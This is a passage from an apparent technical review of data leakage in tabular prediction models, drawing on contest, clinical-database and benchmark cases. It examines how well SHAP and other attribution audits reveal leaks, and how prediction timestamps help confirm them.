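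Leaks also arise when someone joins a table that has no cut-off date to one that does. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a model that predicted which companies would buy certain IBM products. The inputs were each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, and the outcome was a purchase in the following year. The team later added text from the companies' websites, but only the current versions were available. Companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere software often mentioned it on their sites, so the word "WebSphere" appeared to predict a purchase that had already happened. The team deleted the obvious product names but warned that subtler leaks could remain.

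Rosset and colleagues say they found the problem by examining the websites' content. Notes on Claudia Perlich's lecture in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012) instead describe a winning model that relied on the word, so it is unclear whether the team first noticed the problem in the text or in the model.

The lecture notes include two retail examples. In one, free shipping was an excellent predictor of which customers spent a lot because they received it for placing a large order. In the other, the task was to identify jewelry buyers. The organizers had removed jewelry purchases from the inputs but kept only people who had bought something, so anyone whose remaining purchases added up to zero must have bought jewelry. In both cases, the feature the model relied on reveals the mistake, although the notes don't say how anyone first noticed it.

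A leak that comes only from the choice of rows has no such feature. In *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage*, a consultant describes modeling auction prices for a company that wanted only lots selling for under $1,000. He offered to drop the more expensive lots before training, then realized that nobody would know which lots those were before the auction. Earlier contractors had made this mistake, and their model tended to underestimate prices near the limit. Their test data was missing the same lots, so the model seemed to overestimate, and they adjusted it in the wrong direction. The consultant caught the leak by thinking through how the company would use the model. An attribution audit would have missed it because every input was legitimate.

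### Traces of the answer in competition data

The organizers of the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancer in mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had marked suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 unexplained features. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that the patient's ID number was also informative:

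| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Ranking patients by these four ranges alone would give an AUROC of about 0.95. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases, and the ID numbers evidently reflected the source.

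Perlich and colleagues found the pattern through exploratory analysis, in which the modeler examines the data with few assumptions about them. A feature ranking would probably not have revealed it, because modelers normally leave patient IDs out of the inputs. The team used the leak and won the competition, where one task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone with cancer. Models without the ID typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it listed about 1,100 before making one.

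Deleting the ID would not have fully removed the leak. The team took only the spots that were not cancerous and trained a model to recognize a patient's ID range from the 117 image features. It identified the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. Any entrant's model could therefore partly infer a patient's source, and from that the chance of cancer. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every reported score was probably inflated. A SHAP ranking would show this leak spread across unnamed image measurements.

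The same team won another medical contest that year, run by the data-mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The task was to identify hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes, which left some records marked as medical but with no diagnosis, so those patients must have had pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this leak alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's 0.83. Their winning entry scored 0.88.

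Exploratory analysis helped the team find this leak too, but they point out that the scores were also a warning sign. A logistic regression that treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity had an AUROC of 0.80. When the team treated the number as a category, the AUROC rose to 0.88, because the model could give "no codes" its own weight instead of fitting a single slope to all the counts. In an additive model, the shape function for the number of codes would presumably show high risk at zero, which makes no medical sense and would alert a reader. The leak was also easy to use by accident, since the team's automatic feature builder reached 0.88 even without the feature they had made to exploit it.

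*Leakage in data mining* cites two later competitions in which leaks caused controversy, the 2010 INFORMS challenge and the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge. Perlich's lecture described a contest, apparently the INFORMS challenge, to predict whether the stock market would rise or fall. The winning AUROC of 0.999 was enough to show that something was wrong, because short-term price movements are close to random. The winners of the social network challenge succeeded by de-anonymizing the data.

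### SHAP cases outside health

Few published cases outside health show SHAP exposing an outcome proxy, and the closest examples are not from companies' own prediction models. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to classify attacks in Kitsune, a public data set of network traffic. The model's macro-F1 (the average across classes of a score combining precision and recall) was 0.984, but an absolute timestamp among the inputs had inflated it. The model had learned artifacts of how the data set was built instead of real traffic patterns. After the researchers corrected this, macro-F1 fell to 0.662. A column with such a large effect would probably rank high in a SHAP plot.

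In another case, SHAP may not deserve the credit it received. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, studied a water-quality data set whose label came from a threshold rule applied to eight columns. The model's inputs were those eight columns and 20 altered copies of four of them. The researchers say SHAP revealed that the model relied almost entirely on the columns that define the label and on their copies. But the model had no other inputs, so SHAP could not have shown anything else. Recognizing the leak required knowing the labeling rule.

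Their analysis is better evidence for grouping related features. Temperature and its copies together received 50.1% of the total attribution with path-dependent TreeSHAP and 51.8% with the interventional version. The individual columns were less stable. A rescaled copy of temperature moved from third place to second, and it ranked above temperature when the researchers used only real sensor readings.

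In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) audited a popular telephone-company data set used to predict customer churn, meaning which customers will leave. Studies often report accuracies above 95% on this data set. The main fault he found was train–test contamination, which a SHAP ranking would not reveal. Many modelers add artificial churners by interpolating between real ones. When Roy did this before splitting the data, about 36% of the artificial training customers were interpolations of test customers, and the F1 score for churners rose by 13.1 percentage points.

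Roy also thought SHAP ranked the total charges column too high. Total charges are almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months, and removing the column lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, yet TreeSHAP ranked it ninth. He calls the ranking misleading, but it may accurately describe a model that used total charges when it could have used the other two columns. In a leakage audit, this means a model may have used a suspect column even if removing it barely lowers accuracy.

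In credit, researchers more often identify leaks from what the columns mean. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removed 13 columns from the records of Lending Club, an American online lender, before modeling, including the amount recovered after a default and the amount of the last payment. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) used records from the same lender and listed the last payment amount among its inputs, although no lender knows that amount when deciding on a loan. The model was designed to be readable, but this helps reveal leaks only if a reader checks when each value became available.

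The 2018 study also removed the lender's own risk grade and interest rate as leaks. Liashkov and colleagues keep another lender's estimate of default risk because it existed when the loan began. Either choice can be right, depending on the model's purpose. A model for investors choosing among listed loans can use the grade because investors can see it, but a model meant to replace the lender's grading should not depend on it.

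Companies have little reason to publish such cases. Their data are often confidential, and they may see a leak found before launch as an ordinary bug and be embarrassed by one found later. The auction consultant altered details to protect his clients, and Priest did not name the bank. The small number of published cases is therefore poor evidence of how often leaks occur. Rosset and colleagues write that, in their experience, many real-life trial projects suffer from leaks.

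### Automatic leakage flags

Some modeling tools automatically flag possible leaks. DataRobot recommends using such tools, though its post does not explain how their checks work. A typical check measures how well each column alone predicts the outcome and flags any column that scores above a threshold.

*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) gives a formula for a check of this kind. For each value *v* of a feature *f*, the method guesses whichever outcome *c* is most common among the rows with that value. The share of correct guesses is

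*L*(*f*) = Σᵥ (*n*ᵥ / *N*) × max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *f* = *v*),

where *n*ᵥ is the number of rows with value *v* and *N* is the total. Always guessing the most common outcome would already be right for a share *p*ₘₐⱼ of rows, so the final score is

*L*\*(*f*) = (*L*(*f*) − *p*ₘₐⱼ) / (1 − *p*ₘₐⱼ).

A score of 0 means the feature does not improve on that simple guess, and 1 means it determines the outcome.

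This score can be low even for a strongly predictive feature, such as the invented palliative-care code from earlier. Of 5,000 admissions, 100 ended in death. The method predicts death for the 109 patients with the code, which is right for 60, and survival for the other 4,891, which is right for 4,851. *L* is therefore 4,911 / 5,000 = 0.9822. Since *p*ₘₐⱼ is 0.98, *L*\* is 0.0022 / 0.02 = 0.11. This is close to the score of a useless feature, although the odds of death are almost 150 times as high for patients with the code. The score can also be too high. A column with a different value in every row scores 1 even if the values are random, because each prediction is based on the outcome of the same row it is tested on. The score is therefore good at finding identifiers, which was its purpose in the study, but it doesn't show whether they predict anything in new data.

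A threshold on AUROC misses leaks in similar ways. Liashkov and colleagues used to drop any column that had an AUROC above 0.95 by itself. In records from the online lender Bondora, 31 columns contained information from after the lending decision, and the rule caught only one of them. A model trained on the other 30 had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate features. The rule also missed the small-business loan term, which had an AUROC of 0.881. It would have missed even a column recording whether the term was a multiple of 12, which had an AUROC of 0.932.

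SHAP could help in the Bondora case, because it measures how much each column contributes to a model that uses them together. The perfect score would reveal a leak, and an auditor could start with the highest-ranked columns. But a model needs only some of the 30 columns to predict perfectly, so the auditor might have to remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain many times.

Liashkov and colleagues replaced their threshold by asking, for every column, whether the lender could have known the value when it scored the application. They also run eight automatic checks, including whether default can be predicted from blanks, from the order of the rows, or from divisibility by 6, 10 or 12. They test each check by recreating the leak it was designed for and confirming that the check detects it. These tests cannot show whether the checks would catch a kind of leak that nobody has thought of.

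Loading a data file can erase a leak before anyone checks for it. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) examined Edge-IIoTset, a data set of network attacks, and tested how well the text in each column predicted the label. In some columns, the creators' software had written zero as "0" for some labels and "0.0" for others, so the formatting helped reveal the label. The data library pandas can convert both to the same number when it loads the file, which hides the leak from an auditor. A model trained on the converted column can't use the leak either, so whether the leak raised a published score depends on how the researchers loaded the file.

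### Leaks in public benchmarks

Researchers compare algorithms for tabular data on shared collections of data sets, where a leak can favor one algorithm over another. For *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) individually checked 100 data sets from earlier benchmarks and found leaks in 11. One widely used collection had leaks in 7 of its 44 data sets. Its creators had selected data sets semi-automatically, by criteria such as size and how well simple models performed, and these criteria did not exclude the data sets with leaks.

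At least seven of the 11 leaks were train–test contamination. For example, a data set on Facebook posts contains the same post at several points in time, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Algorithms that look up similar training rows benefit most from this. One such algorithm made extreme gains on the Facebook data, and its developers had already reported the leak. An unusual difference in performance between algorithms can be a warning sign, like the jump between the two logistic regressions in the pneumonia contest.

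Two of the other leaks involved the target itself. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) reports that a benchmark's version of a soil data set used the wrong column as the target, which made the task trivial. In another data set, the task was to predict how long a computer takes to multiply two matrices. The original data had four target columns, and the benchmark left three of them among the inputs. Rubachev and colleagues note that with those three included, every other feature had zero importance in a random forest. That is a very clear sign of leakage, but they do not say whether they noticed the importance ranking or the column descriptions first.

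People sometimes keep using a data set after a leak has been found in it. Rubachev and colleagues point out that machine learning has no common procedure for retiring faulty data sets. Liashkov and colleagues rejected HMEQ, a data set on home-equity loans, because a rule had generated its labels, but a 2026 comparison of credit models still used it. The curators of another benchmark, BeyondArena, retired HMEQ in September 2026 after finding many near-duplicate rows. The formatting of numbers and the pattern of missing values were also enough to separate defaulters from other borrowers with an AUROC of 0.953.

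## Leaks that attribution audits miss

An attribution audit can miss a leak even when the software calculates every attribution correctly. Sometimes the leaked column ranks near the top and the reader takes it for a medical finding. In other cases the leak comes from row selection, data processing or the outcome definition, and every column in the ranking looks legitimate.

### Diagnosis codes in plain view

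Ramadan and colleagues built a model that predicts hospital death from diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. The model has an obvious leak, because coders finalize the codes after discharge. Besides the logistic regression described earlier, the researchers trained a random forest (AUROC 0.971) and boosted trees (AUROC 0.973).

They did not publish any SHAP results for these models. For the logistic regression they reported odds ratios, and for the two tree models they used the software's built-in importance scores, called Gini importance and gain, which measure how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. The three rankings differ considerably:

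| Code | Odds ratio in the logistic regression | Rank in the random forest | Rank in the boosted trees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 12 | 3 |
| Brain death | 113 | Below 20 | Below 20 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 1 | 4 |
| Do not resuscitate | Not in top 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Acute respiratory failure | Not in top 20 | 4 | 2 |

Brain death is the most obvious proxy for death, yet it is missing from the top 20 features of both tree models, probably because so few patients have the code that splitting on it improves few predictions. Ranking codes by odds ratio brings rare ones to the top, but their odds ratios are unstable. The largest, 390 for a brain hemorrhage with deep coma, has a confidence interval from 29 to 5,284. The same list includes acute sinusitis, presumably because a few patients with that code happened to die.

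The code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th by gain in the boosted trees, which puzzled Ramadan and colleagues because the injury is not life-threatening. They suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk. That is plausible, but gain has no sign, so the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. A SHAP summary plot or a shape function would have shown the direction.

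The researchers knew about the leak before they produced any of these rankings, and they built the models to illustrate it. The database's documentation also describes the leak. According to the documentation for MIMIC-III, an older version, the codes arise from patient discharges. In MIMIC-IV, according to its documentation, trained professionals determine the diagnoses after reviewing signed notes.

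Many researchers used the codes anyway. In November 2024, Ramadan and colleagues searched for prediction studies based on either database and selected 100, starting with the most cited per year. Ninety-two predicted an event during the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs.

This count doesn't show how many published scores the codes inflated. A diabetes code usually describes something the doctors knew on the first day, and Ramadan and colleagues accept that developers can assume such chronic conditions are known. Two of the 37 also appear to be the preprint and journal version of one study. The review looked only for diagnosis codes, though, so it would not have counted studies with other kinds of leakage.

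### Plausible names in published SHAP plots

No leaked diagnosis code stands out in the SHAP plots from two of the 37 papers, but both studies have timing problems that the plots don't show.

In *Dendrogram of transparent feature importance machine learning statistics*, Huang and Huang (2023) predicted which of 1,176 intensive care patients with heart failure would die in hospital. The four inputs with the highest SHAP values were urine output, white blood cell count, bicarbonate and platelets. A doctor would find nothing odd in that list. The researchers say they chose variables partly because such data are generally available when a patient arrives.

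The tests are available then, but the values in the data are not, because the researchers averaged repeated measurements over each patient's whole hospital stay. Urine output may be an exception, because the paper describes it as a measurement from the first 24 hours. Average bicarbonate was 24.0 among patients who died and 27.4 among those who survived, and the average for those who died may include blood samples from their last hours. The column name "bicarbonate" is the same whether the value comes from the first morning or the entire stay, so the leak is visible only in the methods section.

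The model's AUROC was only 0.662, so the leak wasn't apparent from the score either. A model with a leak can still score poorly if it is badly tuned, the test set is small, or the leaked values are only loosely related to the outcome.

In the paper's table of patients, coders had recorded kidney failure for 38.5% of the survivors but only 23.3% of those who died, even though blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail, was higher among those who died. Codes for anemia, depression and chronic lung disease were also more common among survivors. Ramadan and colleagues' explanation for the corneal injuries might also apply here, with coders listing chronic conditions more fully when there was less acute illness to record. If so, the codes partly reflect how the stay went. A reader checking the table for associations in the unexpected direction could have found this without any model.

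The second paper, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of 28-day mortality*, concerns patients with sepsis and a clotting disorder. The researchers identified conditions such as diabetes and liver disease from discharge codes, but their feature selection dropped all of them. The final model has 17 inputs, and SHAP ranked an organ failure score, variation in red blood cell size, and patient age highest. The SHAP plot shows no leaked codes because the model contains none, but the study still counts as one of the 37.

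The choice of patients is more questionable. The vital signs and laboratory values come from the first 24 hours in intensive care, but the researchers excluded everyone who stayed less than 48 hours, and nobody knows at 24 hours who will stay that long. The rule removes the earliest deaths and the quickest recoveries, so it could make the task easier or harder. The AUROC was 0.828 on held-out patients and 0.913 and 0.923 on data from two other databases, but these scores don't show which, because the researchers applied the same exclusion there. As with the auction lots priced above $1,000, the problem is that rows are missing, which a SHAP plot can't show because it describes only columns.

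These two papers show that a plausible feature ranking is weak evidence that the features were available at prediction time. They can't represent the other 35, some of which may well have shown a leaked code at the top of a plot.

Diagnosis codes can also enter a model through a composite score. The Charlson index, a standard score that adds up points for a patient's other illnesses, sounds like medical history. *Age-adjusted Charlson Comorbidity Index as effective predictor for in-hospital mortality* calculated it from ages and diagnosis codes to predict deaths among cardiac arrest patients in MIMIC-IV. The index gives points for a heart attack, which could be an old one or the cause of the current arrest. A SHAP ranking would show the index as a single row, so an auditor would have to look up its formula and the source of each component to spot possible leakage.

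Researchers sometimes take a plausible feature ranking as reassurance that a model is sound. In *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a study of Brazilian health records, SHAP ranked heart ultrasound scans, chronic kidney disease and age among the most important features for identifying heart failure. Some of the important features matched criteria that experts had drawn up separately. The researchers took this match as a sign that the model had learned real patterns of heart failure rather than "artefacts of coding or noise."

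The match between the top-ranked features and medical knowledge is some evidence against pure noise, but it does little to rule out leakage, since the best outcome proxies are medically plausible too. For example, doctors order a heart ultrasound when they already suspect heart failure. The ranking can't show whether the scan is a leak, because that depends on the model's purpose. The scan is a reasonable feature for finding undiagnosed patients in old records, but it is a leak if the model is meant to predict heart failure before a doctor suspects it.

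### Contamination that belongs to no column

Train–test contamination usually doesn't show up in attributions. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much five common mistakes raise a model's score. The study used six public data sets and two artificial ones, three types of model and five random splits of each data set. It compared each model containing a mistake with a correctly built one on the same split, for a total of 600 paired comparisons.

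| Mistake | Average change in AUROC, in points of 0.01 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all rows | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing the best features using all rows | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaling features using all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
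| Filling gaps with medians computed on all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The first three mistakes use the test labels, and the last two use only the test inputs. Filling missing values with overall medians therefore did no measurable harm here. The formula in the children's respiratory study describes filling them with the average for each diagnosis. That method uses the label, so the finding doesn't extend to it.

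The copied rows are the clearest case of a leak that isn't in any particular column. They raised AUROC by 2.55 points for random forests, because a forest can partly memorize individual rows, but by only 0.65 points for logistic regression. The copies are ordinary rows with correct values, so a shape function or SHAP plot from the contaminated model would show much the same relationships as one from the clean model.

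Choosing features on all the rows is harder to classify. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each data set, then kept the 25 columns that best separated the two outcomes. Some noise columns fit the outcome by chance, and if the selection includes the test rows, the chosen columns fit those rows too and appear to predict the outcome. An auditor would see these columns in the ranking, but in a real study they would be labeled as, for example, genes or blood proteins and look like modest discoveries.

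The first mistake, known as target encoding, does leak through a single column. For example, a developer might replace each doctor's name with the death rate among that doctor's patients. If the developer computes the rate on all the rows, it includes each test patient's own outcome. With two patients per doctor, that outcome makes up half of the rate.

Suppose half of all patients die and doctors have no influence on survival. With two patients per doctor, the doctor's death rate is 0.5 or 1.0 for a patient who died and 0 or 0.5 for one who survived, with both values equally likely in each case. If we pair a patient who died with one who survived, the patient who died has the higher rate in three-quarters of pairs and ties in the rest, so this useless column alone gives an AUROC of 0.75 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.875. With 50 patients per doctor, the AUROC is about 0.58.

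Sharma's experiment shows the same pattern, but the effect is smaller because the models had other inputs too. He added a random categorical column to each data set and varied the number of rows per category. The AUROC of logistic regression rose by 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with 50. SHAP would probably give such a column noticeable weight, but an auditor might not object if the column identified doctors or neighborhoods, because differences between them are easy to believe.

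The averages combine very different results across data sets. Target encoding raised the AUROC by 9.79 points on survey data about extramarital affairs but had almost no effect on a set of wine measurements, where the clean score was already close to 1.0. Two of the mistakes involved artificial noise columns, so the effect sizes are a rough guide. Sharma left outcome proxies out of the benchmark, so it can't show whether contamination inflates scores more or less than proxies do.

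### Observation windows that depend on the outcome

A model can also learn the outcome from how long each patient was observed. Lasko and colleagues describe a common way of preparing sepsis data, in which the record runs from admission until sepsis begins for patients who develop it, and until discharge for everyone else. The time since admission then helps reveal the outcome, as do events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

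Even a harmless column can leak this way. Suppose every patient has a 10% chance each day of getting a routine test that has nothing to do with sepsis. Patients who develop sepsis contribute two days of records and the others contribute six. The chance of at least one test is 1 − 0.9² = 19% in the sepsis group and 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% in the other group. The odds ratio is 0.27, so an additive model with only this feature would put the log-odds of sepsis 1.3 lower for patients who had the test than for those who didn't. SHAP values would correctly show that the model treats the test as protective. An auditor might then attribute this to careful monitoring, much as doctors explained the asthma rule, when the cause is that patients without sepsis have four more days of records.

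Drug researchers call this fault time-window bias. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a 2011 analysis of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that had appeared to protect against lung cancer. Researchers had counted statin use only before diagnosis for patients with lung cancer, but over a longer period for the comparison group, whose members therefore had more time to start taking statins. The usual remedy is to pair each patient with a comparison patient and count drug use for both only up to the date of the diagnosis.

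Equal windows remove that bias, but they don't make a prediction model valid. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a model that predicts childbirth from American insurance claims. The researchers trained it on only one month of claims per woman, from three months before delivery for women who gave birth and three months before a matched date for the others.

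The model did well on test data prepared in the same way as the training data. But its performance collapsed when Yuan and colleagues used it to predict, from January claims, which women would give birth during that year. All the mothers in the training data had been about six months pregnant, so the model had learned to recognize pregnancy, and a woman who gives birth in November, for example, is usually not pregnant in January.

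A model trained from the start on January claims performed between these two extremes, and its performance is a fairer estimate of how predictable births are. More powerful methods made the problem worse. A neural network beat logistic regression on the first test but did worse than logistic regression on the January claims.

Yuan and colleagues don't report attributions, but prenatal visits and scans would presumably be at the top of a SHAP ranking of the first model. These features are accurate, medically correct and recorded before the birth. The leak comes from choosing the month, which requires knowing the date of a future event. A clinic can't pick out the patients who are exactly six months away from a heart attack, so a study that compares such patients with healthy people doesn't show that a model can warn of heart attacks six months ahead.

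The same design can exaggerate the importance of a single measurement. A large international study compared levels of lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people who had just had a heart attack and people who had not. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found if it had measured the heart attack patients at random times before the attack. The association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size if levels were assumed to rise gradually, but hardly changed if they were assumed to jump early and stay high.

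The true course of lipoprotein(a) in these patients is unknown because nobody followed them beforehand. But levels vary over time. Among 7,128 Boston patients who had the test more than once, the standard deviation within one person averaged 12.2 mg/dl, compared with an average level of 49.4 mg/dl. A model trained on the original comparison could therefore give lipoprotein(a) a larger SHAP value than it should have in a forecast, even though the column's name and the sign of its effect are right.

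### A label built from the inputs

*SHAP-based interpretable machine learning for Parkinson's disease severity prediction* is an unusually clear example of a leak that SHAP displayed but the researchers did not recognize. The study used data on 500 patients at a hospital in Kaifeng, China. The original version classified patients with a UPDRS score above 45 as severe and also used that score as an input. The possible leakage first came up in peer review, and the researchers then replaced the severity label.

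The researchers removed UPDRS from the inputs, but every measurement in the new three-out-of-five rule remained. Those measurements took the first six places in the SHAP ranking:

| Input | Criterion in the new label | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---:|
| Non-motor symptom score | Above 40 | 2.76 |
| Serum dopamine | Below 30 ng/mL | 2.39 |
| Age | Above 70 | 2.16 |
| Voice variability | Above 25% | 2.10 |
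| Gait speed | Below 0.8 m/s, or the tremor criterion | 1.55 |
| Tremor amplitude | Above 2.5, or the gait criterion | 1.31 |
| Fine-particle air pollution | None | 0.12 |

The sixth value is about 11 times the highest value among the eight weather and pollution inputs. An auditor who compared the ranking with the label's definition would see at once that the model was reconstructing that definition. The researchers instead wrote that the new label had eliminated "circular prediction patterns." They took the top ranking of non-motor symptoms as evidence that these symptoms are central to the disease.

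The SHAP explanation for a single patient closely resembles the checklist. Non-motor symptoms, dopamine, age and tremor raised the patient's predicted severity, while voice and gait lowered it slightly. The patient's standardized age of 0.78 corresponds to about 76 years, above the cutoff of 70. The researchers say this shows that clinicians can see the reasons for a prediction, but a clinician with the same six measurements could apply the rule directly.

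The model's AUROC of 0.781 does not show that the leak was removed, although the researchers cited this realistic level as a sign that it was. The rule defines which patients are severe, so anyone who counted its criteria would classify all 100 test patients correctly. The model missed 5 of the 20 severe patients and wrongly labeled 13 of the other 80 as severe. It therefore learned a known rule imperfectly, perhaps because only about 82 of the 400 training patients were severe.

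The labeling rule also undermines the study's conclusion about the environment. The researchers describe the small SHAP values for pollution and weather as quantitative evidence that the environment plays a part in the disease. But the six measurements completely determine the label, so no other input can add information. If the model gives any weight to air pollution, it is because it hasn't learned the rule exactly. Pollution might still affect Parkinson's disease, but this model can't provide evidence of it.

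The autism data described earlier have the same structure, and there too the leaking inputs are available on time and have sensible names.

### Planted leaks

Published cases can't show how often attribution misses a leak, because nobody knows how many leaks remain undiscovered. One way to estimate this is to plant leaks and count how many a method finds. Upendra, Dorais and colleagues at SAP, the business software company, did this in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (September 2026). They added 20 columns calculated from the label to databases of linked tables.

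Of these 20 columns, 14 were in the target table, which holds the rows to predict. Three were in a table linked directly to it, and three were two links away. Some columns were exact copies of the label. Others matched it only 70% or 80% of the time, covered half of the rows, or encoded it as text that looked meaningless.

Unlike an ordinary clinical model, the model the researchers used had already been trained on other databases. It receives labeled examples from a new database and predicts further rows without retraining. The planted columns appeared in the labeled examples but not in the rows to predict, so relying on them usually made the predictions worse. A similar problem occurs when a hospital trains a model on archived records and then runs it on new patients, for whom the leaked column is still empty.

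The researchers also used integrated gradients instead of SHAP. This method moves an input in steps from a blank starting point to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. They applied it to a simple linear classifier that stood in for the last stage of the model, so a column could matter to the stand-in but not to the real model, or the reverse.

In one set of tests they planted only three columns, all in the target table. They then ranked every column by attribution, and the software flagged those above an automatic cutoff. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a randomly chosen planted column ranks above a randomly chosen original one.

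| Prediction task | AUROC of the ranking | Planted columns flagged, out of 3 | Original columns flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising site, clicks | 0.911 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertising site, visits | 0.911 | 0 | 0 |
| Event site, ignored events | 0.987 | 3 | 16 |
| Event site, repeat attendance | 1.000 | 3 | 16 |
| Clinical trials, study outcome | 0.991 | 2 | 0 |

The rankings were good on all five tasks, but applying the cutoff identified anywhere from none to all of the leaks. The advertising data had 30 original columns and three planted ones, which make 90 pairs of a planted and an original column. An AUROC of 0.911 means that the planted column ranked higher in 82 of those pairs. The planted columns were near the top but not far enough above the rest to pass the cutoff. Missing them did no visible harm on those two tasks, because they had no effect on the scores.

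False alarms were common on the event site. The cutoff flagged 17 original columns even when the researchers had planted nothing. Deleting those columns from the clean data lowered the macro-F1 score for the first event task from 0.722 to 0.622.

In the clinical trial task, removing two of the three leaks did not help because the third was missed. Macro-F1 was 0.500 without leaks and 0.435 with all three. Removing the two flagged columns left it at 0.434, while removing all three returned it to about 0.500. The missed column, a plain numerical copy of the label, ranked sixth.

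When the researchers planted all 20 columns at once, the cutoff flagged 9 and 10 of them in the two event tasks, 5 in the clinical trial task and none in the advertising tasks. One likely reason is that the planted columns carried the same information, so each received only part of the attribution, as did each of the eight copies of a flag in the SHAP example.

A larger study suggests that a short list of the highest-ranked columns is more useful than an automatic cutoff. In a companion paper with the same main title, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tasks. When they planted three columns in the target table, the five highest-ranked columns included at least one leak in 88% of runs. With all 20 planted, the figure was 94%. Leaks in linked tables were much harder to find, partly because less of their information reached the model.

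The researchers also compared integrated gradients with two simpler methods. One measures each column's association with the label, and the other removes each column in turn and measures the change in performance. All three generally ranked leaks better in the target table than in linked tables. Again, deleting the flagged columns did not reliably restore the clean result, even when they included some of the leaks.

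The companion study's one test with real columns used a database of sales orders. The researchers counted a field as a possible leak if it was a prediction target in another task. For example, the delivery terms of a whole order can reveal those of a single item. Including these fields lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.362 to 0.293, and deleting the columns that the software flagged raised it only to 0.294.

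These experiments measure an automatic rule applied to an unusual kind of model, so the recall figures don't apply directly to a person reading a SHAP plot. A person can ignore a flagged column that is obviously harmless, or look up one that ranks sixth. But this only helps if they check the columns against outside information. The Parkinson's researchers had written the labeling rule themselves, and leaked columns filled the top six places in their ranking.

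## Confirming a suspected leak and repairing the model

A high attribution is only a reason for suspicion, because a strong legitimate predictor looks the same. Suppose a column records whether an ambulance crew had to restart the patient's heart on the way to the hospital, and has the same counts as the invented palliative-care code from earlier. A model trained on either column alone has an AUROC of 0.795, with the same SHAP values and shape function. Removing the column lowers the AUROC to 0.5 in both cases. The ambulance entry exists when the patient arrives but the palliative-care code doesn't, and nobody can learn this from the model.

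To confirm a suspected leak, the auditor defines the prediction time, traces when each suspect value entered the database, and checks with the people who record it. If a value was entered after the prediction time, the auditor removes its column and any others that carry the same information, retrains the model, and tests it on later data.

### Fixing the prediction time

Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to define the prediction time in advance. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a later time to keep a useful feature.

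The same column can be a leak at one prediction time and legitimate at another. Mechanical ventilation was a leak in the model of intensive care admission described earlier, but *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026) could fairly keep it as an input to a model of recovery from this nerve disease. That model runs when the patient leaves the hospital, and by then the staff know whether the patient needed a ventilator. The paper also warns against using the model at admission.

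*Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias because of their predictors, mostly for timing reasons. Seven final models used the total time the catheter was in place, although their developers nominally intended them for use around insertion or admission, when that total is still unknown. In one study, it was 21 days for infected patients and 7 days for the others. Where the reports gave coefficients, catheter time had the largest weight of any predictor. A doctor would not object to that ranking, since long catheter use does raise the risk of infection.

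### Why the storage time is the safest timestamp

A laboratory result has at least two times. According to MIMIC's *labevents* documentation, `charttime` is usually when staff took the specimen, and `storetime` is when the result became available. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 07:00 on Monday and the laboratory reports bacteria at 10:00 on Tuesday. The result isn't available yet when a model runs at noon on Monday, but a data set filtered by `charttime` would include it. Filtering by `storetime` would exclude it.

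Nursing observations have a similar problem. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* describes a nurse who completes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, while the software records the scheduled time of 08:00. A model trained to predict at 10:00 would then learn from an entry that was not made until 11:31. A large share of timestamps on the exact hour suggests that the software is recording scheduled times. The guide recommends using storage time for the inputs but clinical time for the outcome, because an infection should count from when the patient had it, even if the laboratory confirmed it a day later.

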